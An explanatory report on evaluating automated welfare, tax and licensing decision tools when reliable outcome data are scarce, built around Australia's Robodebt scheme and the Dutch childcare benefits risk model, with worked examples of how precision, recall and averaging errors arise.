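# Testing government AI for welfare, tax and licensing decisions when reliable outcome data are scarce

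## Why the right answer is often unknown in welfare, tax and licensing decisions

Benefit offices, tax authorities and licensing bodies use software to help decide who receives a payment, whose tax return gets a closer look and who keeps a licence to drive, trade or practise. Some of this software is artificial intelligence in the current sense of the term, but much of it is a short list of rules or a comparison of two databases. Testing such a tool means running it on cases and comparing its output with the best available finding of what the correct decision was in each case. This finding is called the reference answer, or ground truth. *Fraud and Improper Payments* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to the US Congress from its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, lists reliable ground truth among the things agencies need if AI is to help them against fraud and payment errors.

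Agencies often do not know the right answer in a case. They have plenty of records, but a record contains a label, the outcome that somebody wrote down, which may or may not match the correct decision. Many cases have no label at all.

### Four kinds of tool

A fixed rule applies conditions that someone wrote in advance. For example, a licensing office's program might suspend a taxi driver's licence on the day the insurance certificate on file expires. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the program can compare it with the law. But the program cannot detect that the driver renewed the insurance last week and that the new certificate is still in the post room.

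Data matching compares two sets of records to find people whose entries disagree. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, for people with no income, compares applications with bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. A mismatch is a reason to make further enquiries, and problems start when an office treats it as proof that the applicant has an income.

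A risk score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely a case is to be wrong or fraudulent. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns with its Discriminant Function system. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), this statistical model is trained on audits of randomly selected returns, and the agency uses it to help choose returns for its ordinary audits, which aim to collect unpaid tax.

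Language models, the technology behind current chatbots, can help either staff or applicants. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates how staff could use one in SNAP, the main US food-aid programme. After a caseworker reaches a preliminary decision, the model reads the case documents, checks the eligibility decision and the amount against the state's written instructions, and flags suspected errors for a person to review before payment. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that analyses SNAP cases. Tools for applicants are usually chatbots that answer questions about a claim. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots on the websites of 25 US states, though most matched questions to prepared answers and made little use of advanced AI.

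A missing reference answer is a bigger problem for some tools than for others. Lawyers can check a fixed rule against the statute without any outcome data. But a risk score is useful only if high-scoring cases turn out to be wrong more often than low-scoring ones, and testing that requires outcome data.

### How the reference answer goes missing

Sometimes the right answer is unknown because nobody recorded the facts that determine it. Suppose a food-aid applicant has a job and does not mention it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that a language model cannot catch this, since the documents would contain no sign of the missing wages. A human reviewer with the same file would miss it too, so a test that uses the reviewer's verdict as the reference answer would count both the claim and the model's answer as correct. Missing paperwork has a similar effect. Thomas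 explains that under US law, an agency that cannot tell whether a payment was proper must include it in its estimate of improper payments, so the published totals mix known errors with payments that may have been proper. Some programmes, including Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the federal cash-welfare programme, publish no estimate even though the law requires one.

More often, the right answer is known only for the cases that someone chose to investigate. Statisticians call these selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls the problem "ubiquitous" and gives the example of a small-loans company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers' decisions. The company had repayment data only for loans that the officers had approved. D'Amour could therefore check whether the borrower had defaulted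 when the model would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but had no outcome to check when the model would have approved a loan that an officer refused. A benefit office that investigates on suspicion has much the same problem. It can test a new tool on the claims that its old procedure selected, but not on the others, because it doesn't know the right answers for them.

A common way around this is to train the model on some investigated cases and test it on others, as though they represented everyone. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice as potentially invalid, because performance on a selected group may not carry over to the population on which the tool will be used. The error need not be random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with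 Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy figures computed only from observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most.

Labels taken from past decisions can also be wrong. Federal reviewers judged 34% of SNAP denials improper in 2019 and 45% in 2023, according to figures that Ho and colleagues collect. Those counts include procedural faults such as inadequate notice, so some of the households were not entitled to food aid anyway, but such denials should not be treated as a record of correct answers. Ho and colleagues also quote a Wisconsin official who said of a model trained on four million past staff decisions that "it made no mistakes", a claim whose meaning they call unclear. If the official meant that the model agreed with the staff, it also reproduced their mistakes. The recorded reason for a decision can be wrong even when the decision itself is right. Over six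 years, New Zealand's welfare ministry recorded thousands of refused food grants under the code "not an essential need". Hickey (2026), in *When the Welfare System Gets It Wrong, an Apology Is Not Enough*, reports the ministry's explanation that staff had used an incorrect code and that the refusals themselves were not necessarily wrong. A model trained on those files to predict the reason for refusal would learn the incorrect one.

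Accurate records can also mislead when they capture something related to the outcome of interest instead of the outcome itself. Such records are called proxy labels. Coston and colleagues give the example of models that predict re-arrest instead of reoffending, which partly measure whom the police tend to arrest. In a benefit office, "was investigated" may stand in for "was ineligible", and "was overpaid" for "committed fraud". Payment error is much broader than fraud. The SNAP payment error rate, which was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, covers underpayments as well as overpayments, most of them unintentional, as Blake points out.

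Some answers arrive years late. Fraud, for example, is a legal finding that only a court or another adjudicating body can make. In US unemployment insurance, both the worker and the employer can appeal the first decision to an administrative law judge, and the label in the database may change until the appeal ends. If nobody appeals, the first decision stands whether it was right or not. The rule that defines a correct answer can also remain unsettled. South Africa put its relief grant on a new legal footing in April 2022. The High Court struck down the regulations behind the automated bank checks in January 2025, and Wits University's article describes an appeal still awaiting its hearing in August 2026. So for more than four years, there was no final ruling on whether refusals based on these checks were lawful.

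Finally, the person may be in no register at all. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, over half of them children whose births nobody registered. Around 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have such proof, but in nine countries in the region fewer than 70% do. An eligible family without papers may never apply, so there is no claim to score or refusal to appeal. A tool could therefore decide every application correctly while the programme misses a large share of the people it is meant to help.

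The problems of unrecorded facts and unregistered people are worst where registers are on paper, incomplete or unlinked. An office there may be able to establish a household's income only by visiting, and it has few records to use for data matching. Paper records also slow appeals. Rich countries have both problems too. Ho and colleagues report that only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for unemployment insurance in 2022. Most of the rest said they did not think they were eligible, and it is impossible to tell from the claims files whether they were right. Rich countries' registers are not always linked either. According to Thomas, the US Treasury's Do Not Pay service, which agencies use to avoid paying people who have died, had the full federal death data only under a temporary arrangement due to lapse in December 2026.

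Selective labels, wrong labels and late appeals come from the way agencies choose cases and reach decisions, so better computers do not fix them. A rich state with a good risk score may even have more lopsided records than a poorer state, because it sends its investigators almost entirely to the claims the score flags.

### Counting errors in 10,000 claims

An invented example shows how these gaps affect a test. An agency has 10,000 claims, and the tool flags 1,000 of them. A claim is wrong if the law entitles the claimant to a different amount, or to nothing. A perfect investigator who looked at all 10,000 claims would find the following.

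| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 580 | 9,420 | 10,000 |

The 600 correct claims that the tool flags are false positives, and the 180 wrong claims that it lets through are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all claims that are wrong, which is 5.8% (580 of 10,000).

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong (400 of 1,000, or 40%). Recall is the share of wrong claims that the tool flags (400 of 580, or 69%). The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the tool flags (600 of 9,420, or 6.4%).

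The tool's false positive rate is only 6.4%, yet 60% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. This happens because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by about sixteen to one, so even a small share of the correct claims is a lot of people. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with precision, the share of flagged claims that are actually wrong, and a vendor can use that confusion to make the tool seem fairer than it is. Overall accuracy is even less informative. The tool classifies 9,220 claims correctly, or 92.2%, while a tool that never flagged anything would reach 94.2%.

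Suppose the agency investigates only the flagged claims, as agencies with few investigators tend to do. It can then fill in only the top row of the table. It can report a precision of 40%, but it does not learn the figure of 180, so it cannot calculate recall, the base rate or the false positive rate, which all need the second row. Recall would be 95% if the tool had missed 20 wrong claims and 18% if it had missed 1,800, but the agency's files would look the same in either case. Without any information about the 9,000 unflagged claims, the agency cannot rule out that none of them are wrong or that all of them are, so recall could be anywhere from 100% down to about 4%.

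Precision is hard to interpret without the second row. Against a base rate of 5.8%, a precision of 40% means that the tool finds wrong claims about seven times as often as picking at random would. If 40% of all claims were wrong, the same precision would be no better than picking at random. Even the top row depends on sound investigations. If investigators were mistaken about 100 of the 400 flags they upheld, the true precision would be 30%, but the agency would still report 40%.

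### Why the question comes before deployment

The harm a false positive does depends on how the agency responds to a flag. If staff check the claim while payments continue, the 600 people in the example may never notice. If the flag stops the payment, 600 households go without until someone clears them. For someone who lives from one payment to the next, Hickey writes, an interrupted benefit can mean an empty fridge, unpaid rent, missed medication or new debt. A successful appeal restores the money but does not undo an eviction or a loan. California's unemployment agency stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's system had marked as potentially fraudulent, and about 600,000 of them proved legitimate, according to Ho and colleagues. Those claimants had already gone without payment by the time anyone could count the errors. Debt notices can also do harm before errors are established.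 In Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, people were repaying money for years before courts and inquiries found against the state.

Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision, the procedure that the state owes a person depends partly on the "risk of an erroneous deprivation", and an agency that has not measured how often its tool errs does not know that risk. The argument rests on American constitutional law, but the practical problem exists elsewhere too. A tool can make thousands of mistakes before the first appeal is heard, and appeals correct cases one at a time, for the people who bring them.

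It also helps to ask early for a statistical reason. Once the tool decides which claims investigators open, each new year of records consists mainly of claims the tool flagged. When the agency retrains or re-tests the tool on those records, the wrong claims that the tool missed remain undetected. Before deployment, the agency still has a procedure that does not depend on the tool and can compare the tool with it.

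Delays also harm applicants. Early in the pandemic, around 10% of first-time applicants for US unemployment benefits waited more than seventy days for their money, and a tool that sped up sound claims would have spared many of them hardship. The staff decisions that a tool would replace can also be poor, as the SNAP denials show. Ho and colleagues therefore want agencies to measure both the human and the automated procedure, to learn which is more likely to take a benefit away wrongly.

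## Testing the rules before any outcomes exist

An agency can find many faults in a fixed rule or a data-matching system without knowing the outcome of any real case. A lawyer makes up some people and works out what each should receive under the law, and a tester checks whether the program gives the same answer.

Such tests would have been enough to catch the error in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the Department of Human Services used the scheme to demand repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Services Australia, which now runs these payments, calls it the Income Compliance Program. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023. Much of the commission's report concerns how officials and ministers behaved, but the calculation itself was also wrong, and anyone could have found the error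 by checking it by hand.

### How income averaging worked

Recipients of many Australian benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment shrinks once that fortnight's earnings pass a threshold, as Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* explains. The Tax Office normally holds only a yearly earnings total from each employer and the dates of employment.

The department had compared these two sets of records for years. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes the old procedure at Centrelink, the department's welfare service. Glenn was then the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the riskiest-looking ones, about 20,000. They asked the recipient for payslips and, if those did not settle the matter, used legal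 powers to get payroll records from the employer. Staff could spread the year's earnings evenly over the fortnights only after trying every other way to find the actual amounts.

Robodebt made this last resort the normal procedure. The department wrote to recipients asking them to confirm or correct the tax figures online. If a recipient did not reply, filled in only some of the fortnights or accepted the yearly total, the system spread the missing income evenly over the employment period the employer had reported. It then recalculated the benefit and sent a demand for the difference. The department stopped asking employers for pay records, so recipients had to find payslips that could be more than five years old. It expected to do about 783,000 of these reviews in 2016–17.

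### Checking that the law permits the calculation

The cheapest test is to have a lawyer review the formula before anyone writes code. The lawyer needs a written description of every step, including what the program does when information is missing, and should be able to name the legal provision that permits each step.

Robodebt failed this test in 2014. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) quotes a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, who advised that a debt derived from annual smoothing "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 another official there advised strongly against the proposal. The royal commission found that officials at Human Services had completely misunderstood the section of the Social Security Act they relied on, which allows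 a form of averaging in specific circumstances.

The commission accepted that staff could lawfully use averaging when other evidence showed that the average matched actual earnings, for example when a recipient confirmed having earned a regular wage. A reviewer therefore needs to know both the formula and when the program will apply it.

The scheme went ahead despite the advice because officials removed the references to averaging from the proposal without changing the calculation. The version that went to a cabinet committee in March 2015 included a promise that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments, so a lawyer who read only that document would have found little to object to. Checking the technical specification, or the program itself, is safer than checking a policy summary. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging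 did not comply with the law, and that November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

Similar doubts have arisen about other Australian systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examines whether two agencies acted lawfully when they used automated processes to cancel job seekers' payments.

### Invented cases with known answers

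Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight to someone with no earnings. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, so it is zero once earnings reach $1,350.

Ana has no earnings for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming for the other 13, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports the correct total of $26,000 but gives the whole year as her period of employment. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her income is $1,000 a fortnight, which is $850 above the threshold and would cut her benefit by $425. The system applies that cut to the 13 fortnights she was on benefit and bills her for $5,525.

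Ben is on benefit all year. He earns $300 in every second fortnight and does not declare it. Each of those 13 payments should have been $75 lower, so he owes $975. But his income averages $150 a fortnight, exactly at the threshold, so the system calculates no debt.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 for 13 fortnights, then $2,000 for 13 | $300 and $0 in turn |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $150 |
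| Debt under the fortnightly rule | $0 | $975 |
| Debt found by averaging | $5,525 | $0 |

The department could have taken Ana's case from its own guidelines. According to a passage that Glenn quotes, averaging over 12 months gives the wrong result when someone worked for only part of the year and was entitled to the full rate for the rest. Real cases followed the same pattern. A woman whom Glenn calls Ms H told investigators that she had left her job in November 2010, moved and then claimed benefit. The tax data showed her working for the whole financial year, and the system billed her $5,874.53. The department later reduced the debt to zero.

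Testers can easily choose cases that miss the fault. Glenn found that the system's rules could deal correctly with leave pay, allowances and various exemptions if the recipient had entered accurate figures for every fortnight. The system would therefore have passed a test that used only invented people who did so. Testers also need to include someone who never replies, someone who fills in only half the fortnights, and someone like Mr S, a casual security guard in Glenn's report. Mr S accepted the tax figure because it was the correct total for the year, and got a debt of $3,777.43 that staff later cut to zero.

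Whether averaging gives the right debt also depends on the amounts earned. It would have done so if Ben had earned $400 and $800 in turn, because the benefit falls at a constant rate as earnings rise from $150 to $1,350. Test cases should therefore have earnings on both sides of each threshold, and should include people who start or stop claiming during the year.

Invented cases cover only the situations their writers thought of. They also depend on the lawyers' reading of the law, so if the lawyers misread a provision and the programmers follow that reading, the program will pass the tests and still be wrong.

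### Paired cases

Even when the right answer is hard to work out, a tester can invent two people who differ only in one legally irrelevant fact and check that the program gives both the same answer.

A tester can compare Ana with a hypothetical claimant who spends the same 13 fortnights on benefit and stops claiming on the same day, but does not find a job. Under a fortnightly test, later earnings do not affect what the state owed either of them for those fortnights. Yet averaging produces a debt of $5,525 for Ana and none for the other claimant.

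Another pair could differ only in how the recipient writes the employer's name. Glenn reports concerns that the system failed to recognise properly declared income when recipients wrote "Maccas" for McDonald's, or gave a company's trading name instead of its legal name. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, includes a departmental whistle-blower's account of income being counted twice because employers were misidentified. A few hundred pairs with different versions of employers' names would have shown whether the system made these errors.

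Paired tests can reveal faults but cannot show that a tool is accurate, because a program that gives everyone the same wrong answer passes every test. A risk score may also stay the same in every pair when testers change only the applicant's nationality. The model may still score real applicants of one nationality higher, because postcode and work history can carry much of the same information as nationality.

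### Why the scheme produced debts and not credits

If averaging is simply inaccurate, we might expect it to find that the state owed some people money. *Robodebt not only Broke the Laws of the Land* (Cressie, 2023) examines this using Jensen's inequality, a theorem that compares applying a formula to an average with averaging the formula's results. Applying the formula to the average gives the same or a lower figure if the formula's graph is convex (bends upwards), and the same or a higher figure if it is concave (bends downwards).

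When plotted against income, the invented benefit is flat at $600 until income reaches $150, where it turns downwards (a concave bend). It flattens out again at an income of $1,350 (a convex bend). Cressie argues that averaging makes people look overpaid when their earnings vary around the convex bend, and underpaid when they vary around the concave one.

Ben's earnings vary around the concave bend. His correct benefit is $600 in one fortnight and $525 in the next, or $562.50 on average. Using his average income gives $600, which overstates his benefit by $37.50 a fortnight, or $975 over the year. Because he hid his earnings, this error cancels out his debt. If he had declared them and received the right amount, the same calculation would wrongly show that the state owed him $975.

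Ana's earnings span both bends, and the convex one has the larger effect. If she had claimed all year, her correct benefit would have averaged $300 a fortnight, but the benefit calculated from her averaged income would have been $175. Over 26 fortnights, that difference accounts for $3,250 of her bill. The other $2,275 arises because the system recalculated only the fortnights in which she had received benefit. It did not credit her with the $175 she would have been due, on the same averaged income, in each of the 13 fortnights after she stopped claiming.

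So the inequality predicts credits as well as debts. Cressie accepts this and suggests that a line of code might have made the system ignore credits. A later article, *The Robodebt Tragedy* (Trewin, Fisher and Cressie, 2023), presents the lack of credits as a predictable consequence of the inequality itself, but Ben's case shows that this cannot be the whole explanation.

The way the department chose cases offers a simpler one. According to Glenn, it compared each person's declared earnings for the year with the total in the tax records, and selected cases by their risk of overpayment. If Ben declares his earnings, both totals are $3,900, so nobody recalculates his benefit. Ana had no earnings to declare while on benefit, but the tax records show $26,000. The department therefore selected honest people who had worked for part of the year and left out many people who would have received a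 credit from averaging.

### Simulated populations

Ana's case proves that averaging can create a false debt. To estimate how often it does, a tester can generate thousands of artificial people with realistic earnings and run the program on all of them. Cressie proposes one run in which everyone has received the right benefit, so any debt is a false positive, and a second in which everyone owes something, so any finding of no debt is a false negative.

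Together the two runs give the false positive rate and recall, but not precision, which also depends on the base rate. A simulation cannot supply the base rate. If only 1% of the 10,000 claims in the earlier example had been wrong, precision would have been about 10% instead of 40%, with the same false positive rate and recall.

The answer also depends on the earnings used in the simulation. Averaging wrongly bills at least the share of simulated honest people who resemble Ana, whether that is one in ten or half. An expert who reported to the royal commission explains on the tax-policy blog Austaxpolicy that the assumption of stable earnings was unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

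The department could test averaging on real earnings instead of invented ones. Staff doing manual reviews had entered people's actual fortnightly pay into a debt calculator, so the department could recalculate the same people's debts by averaging and compare the results. It made a comparison of this kind in 2014. According to the Attorney-General's Department, just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual figure. This percentage counts differences of any size, whether the debt was too high or too low, so it is not the share of people who owed nothing. But it was a strong reason to find out the size and direction of the differences, and the department had the result before the scheme went to cabinet.

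### Changing one assumption at a time

In a sensitivity analysis, a tester changes one assumption, keeps everything else the same and records how much the result changes. Assumptions that change the result a lot need supporting evidence.

Ana's debt depends on the dates that her employer reported to the Tax Office, which collected them for its own purposes. If the employer reports the correct 13 fortnights, averaging produces no debt. If the reported starting date is one fortnight too early, she gets a bill for $600, and if it is seven fortnights too early, the bill is $4,025. Glenn describes how such errors could happen routinely. A student might work for two weeks in each holiday, and the employer might report one continuous job from the first day to the last.

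The assumed response rate to the letter also needed testing. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, according to Self Employed Australia's extracts. The system would average income in about 173,000 cases if a fifth of the letters went unanswered, and in about 520,000 if three-fifths did.

Trewin and colleagues found no sign that the department had done a sensitivity analysis, even though the Tax Office had repeatedly warned about averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that departments document the basis and data sources for the assumptions in such budget proposals. It also wanted agencies to make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts, who could run tests like these.

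### What the department tested instead

The department did run trials of the new procedure on 2,600 people in May and June 2015, with staff doing the work that the online system would later do. Glenn reports that about 70% of the reviews ended in a debt, averaging $2,546. Only 40% of the people responded to the first letter, and half of those chose to go ahead with the tax figures. About 2% appealed, which was below the normal rate.

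These figures measure how much money the procedure would bring in, not whether people owed it. A false debt raised the 70% figure just as a real one did. The low appeal rate was weak evidence too, since people like Mr S could not tell that the calculation was wrong. When the department wrote up the pilot, review officers had finished only eight of the appeals and had changed the decision in seven, mostly because of slight miscalculations.

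Trewin and colleagues call the pilot's design "clearly unsound" because it failed to detect obvious flaws. The royal commission thought the results contained a clear warning. In a passage that Self Employed Australia reproduces, it called them "alarming", because 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to end in debts that were "probably inaccurate, because they were based on averaging". The proportion of people who did not respond was also much higher than the budget had assumed. Half of those who did respond went ahead with the tax figures, so only about a fifth of the people in the pilot can have given staff anything to check those figures against.

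The two criticisms are compatible. The pilot could not measure the error rate because it had no reference answers, but it showed that the procedure would rarely obtain the information needed for a correct decision. Staff could have obtained reference answers for a few hundred of the cases by asking employers for payroll records, as they had done under the old procedure. Instead, the general manager responsible gave instructions that a draft brief on the results for the head of the department should go no further.

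From July 2015 staff applied the new approach manually to another 100,000 cases. They no longer contacted employers, and they averaged the income of anyone who did not reply. Nobody was checking the answers, so the larger number of cases did not make this a better test. The cases were also unrepresentative because they carried the highest risk after the 20,000 or so that staff normally investigated. Glenn points out that a larger share of the remaining cases might involve no debt. The way people replied also changed, from speaking to an officer at this stage to using a website later.

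The online system began with a limited release of 1,000 cases in July 2016 and rolled out fully in September. A release of that size can show whether letters go out and web pages load. It could also have given a useful estimate of the error rate if someone had established the right answer in each case. After a wave of complaints, the department tested a redesigned website with 26 users in early 2017. Glenn found the new version easier to use, but it could still average people's income.

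### What the Ombudsman found

Glenn's report of April 2017 gave the government some support, finding that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. Ana's bill for $5,525 is also accurate in this sense, because the arithmetic is correct if the department knows only that she earned $26,000 over the year. Glenn had checked that the system followed its rules, which doesn't establish that people owed the money. The report acknowledged that missing information could affect the size of a debt.

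About 20% of the people who received a first letter turned out to have no debt, and critics called this an error rate. Glenn also rejected that criticism, because the letter only asked people to explain a discrepancy and the share had been similar under the manual procedure, between 17% and 26%. In the terms used here, those people were false positives of the data matching, so the figure does measure one kind of error. But it leaves out the false debts, which were among the other 80%. That group included everyone whose debt came from averaging after they had failed to reply. The similar share under the manual procedure is not very reassuring either, because staff could then get payroll records before deciding that there was a debt, whereas under Robodebt they could raise a debt because someone had not replied.

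During the inquiry, Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, and it said it had not. He concluded that the department could not say how many debts were wrong or by how much, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied.

The report's only figures for individual people come from complaints. In six of these cases, reassessment cut the combined debt from about $20,600 to about $1,700. People with badly inflated debts are more likely to complain, so the six cases cannot show what was typical. A critic writing on Austaxpolicy cites these cases to support the claim that averaged debts were nearly always false or greatly inflated, but they cannot establish that.

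According to the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission found that the two departments had also deceived the Ombudsman's office during its inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) reported on six people referred by the royal commission and found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

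This kind of conduct can undermine a legal check or an outside inquiry, because both often rely on officials to describe the system. Running Ana's case through the program tests it without relying on anyone's description.

### Unlawful debts and wrong amounts

In 2020 the government conceded that about 470,000 of some 567,000 averaged debts were invalid. Trewin and colleagues describe these as "falsely raised" and put the scheme's false positive rate at around 80%. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explains that the government reduced to zero every debt that rested wholly or partly on averaging, without first finding that each amount was wrong. The department raised all 470,000 by an unlawful method, but some of the people concerned had been overpaid. Ms G, one of Glenn's complainants, still owed $610 of her original $2,914 after staff had looked at her payslips.

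The 80% is also a share of the debts raised, so even if every cancelled debt had been entirely false, it would be evidence about precision, not the false positive rate.

Some debts were for the wrong amount. Deanna Amato, a former student, brought the case that led the Federal Court to rule against averaging in November 2019. She had received a bill for just over $3,200, plus a 10% penalty. During the litigation, Centrelink obtained records from her employers and reduced the debt to $1.48, and a later information request showed that it had underpaid her by $480, according to the blog Progress in Political Economy.

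There is no reliable count of how many debts were like hers. One minister quoted an error rate of about 1%, which turned out to refer to clerical mistakes. A minister in the next government put the rate at 27% or more. Cressie notes that nobody had published a consistently reliable figure. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, and once it had cancelled the debts, it no longer needed to work out the correct amount of each one.

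## What records of past investigations can and cannot show

No statute specifies what a risk score should be, so lawyers cannot check one the way they could have checked Robodebt's formula. Agencies usually test scores on old case files instead. They run the model on claims that staff have already investigated and count how often a high score goes with a bad outcome. The files can make this test unreliable, because a case marked "fraud" may involve only a missing signature or an unanswered letter, and the investigated claims may differ from those never investigated.

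### What the Dutch risk model learned from

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) puts the state's share at up to 96% for low-income families and a third for high-income ones. Parents receive the money in advance. After the year ends, the tax authority works out the final amount and reclaims any excess.

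From April 2013 to November 2019 the authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, used a "risk classification model" to choose claims for checking by hand. A letter to parliament from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister responsible, explains how it worked. Each month, before childcare and rent benefit payments went out, the model gave every undecided claim a score between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.05. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for, without seeing the scores or the reasons for them. New applicants got no money until the check was over, which could take months. People already on the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

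The model learned from thousands of claims labelled "correct" or "incorrect". At first these were mostly claims that staff had already checked by hand. Toeslagen later added claims selected by the model and some drawn at random. Staff drew on past experience to choose which indicators the model could use, according to a second letter, published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. The model then calculated which indicators were associated with incorrect claims. It therefore predicted whether Toeslagen's staff would find fault with a claim. Adding random cases made the examples more representative, but the same department still decided which of them were incorrect.

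One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Toeslagen included it partly because of the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. It also included the indicator because staff had found more mistakes in claims from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes had trouble applying. If the same label is used for fraud and for mistakes on a form, it cannot show which one occurred. Lacking Dutch nationality raised the score, but never enough on its own to get a claim selected. The effect shrank as the model received more correct claims from foreign applicants. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

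In its July 2020 report, *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax service €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data, as the tax-information service Nextens reported. In a further letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) disclosed a second indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which was used to show how long they had been in the country.

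### How a small error became a large debt

Until the end of 2019, Toeslagen applied the law strictly. Amnesty International reports that the authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments if a parent had not signed the contract with the childcare centre, or had paid their own share of the fees late or not in full. A family that had received €10,000 and underpaid its own share by €50 could owe the full €10,000, and poorer families owed more because they had received more.

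The Dutch State Secretary for Finance acknowledged that Toeslagen, the benefits office, had wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send in documents or when it failed to record the documents properly itself. Some of these claims contained no error, but they could still have gone into the training data as incorrect.

A more serious label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", barred parents from repaying in instalments. Amnesty, drawing on a 2020 parliamentary inquiry, reports that the authority applied this label by default to parents it had marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. The authority did not look for evidence of intent. A fraud model trained on that label would therefore have predicted large debts.

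The inquiry called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet fell in January 2021. By the summer of 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation. The government had completed almost all the individual assessments by the end of 2025, according to its progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026).

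The label "recognised victim" is also doubtful. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, in which seven people who had worked closely on the assessments said that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, recognition does not prove that the original decision was wrong, so a tester could not use it as the reference answer without checking.

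### Harm from the model, the law and manual fraud hunts

The model's role was to select which applicants staff checked. Of the childcare applicants it selected, 23% had a partner, compared with 86% of all applicants, according to an official comparison, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*. People with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were also over-represented. These families faced the delays and strict rules more often than others.

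The rules caused much of the harm after claims were selected. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), an official study of case files by Toeslagen, compared 1,200 claims that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. It found no sign that staff had treated the model's cases more harshly. Among the childcare files, excluding a group chosen because the parents were recognised victims, 146 of 500 parents selected by the model were later recognised as victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. This suggests that the reason a file was selected made little difference once it reached a caseworker. But the study sampled equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as "stopped" or "reduced", so it cannot show whether "stopped" was a more common outcome among the model's cases. The comparison for rent benefit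 failed because staff had often not checked the other group by hand.

Manual fraud investigations caused separate harm. From 2013 a joint team of the tax service looked for organised fraud, often at childcare providers. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that Toeslagen ran searches that counted applicants by nationality, and that in two investigations it followed up a tip by requesting data on every applicant of a particular nationality. The regulator judged this discriminatory as well. Staff did not need the model for any of this, although the Staatssecretaris van Financiën later disclosed that Toeslagen had added risk scores to the assessments of tips that could lead to such investigations.

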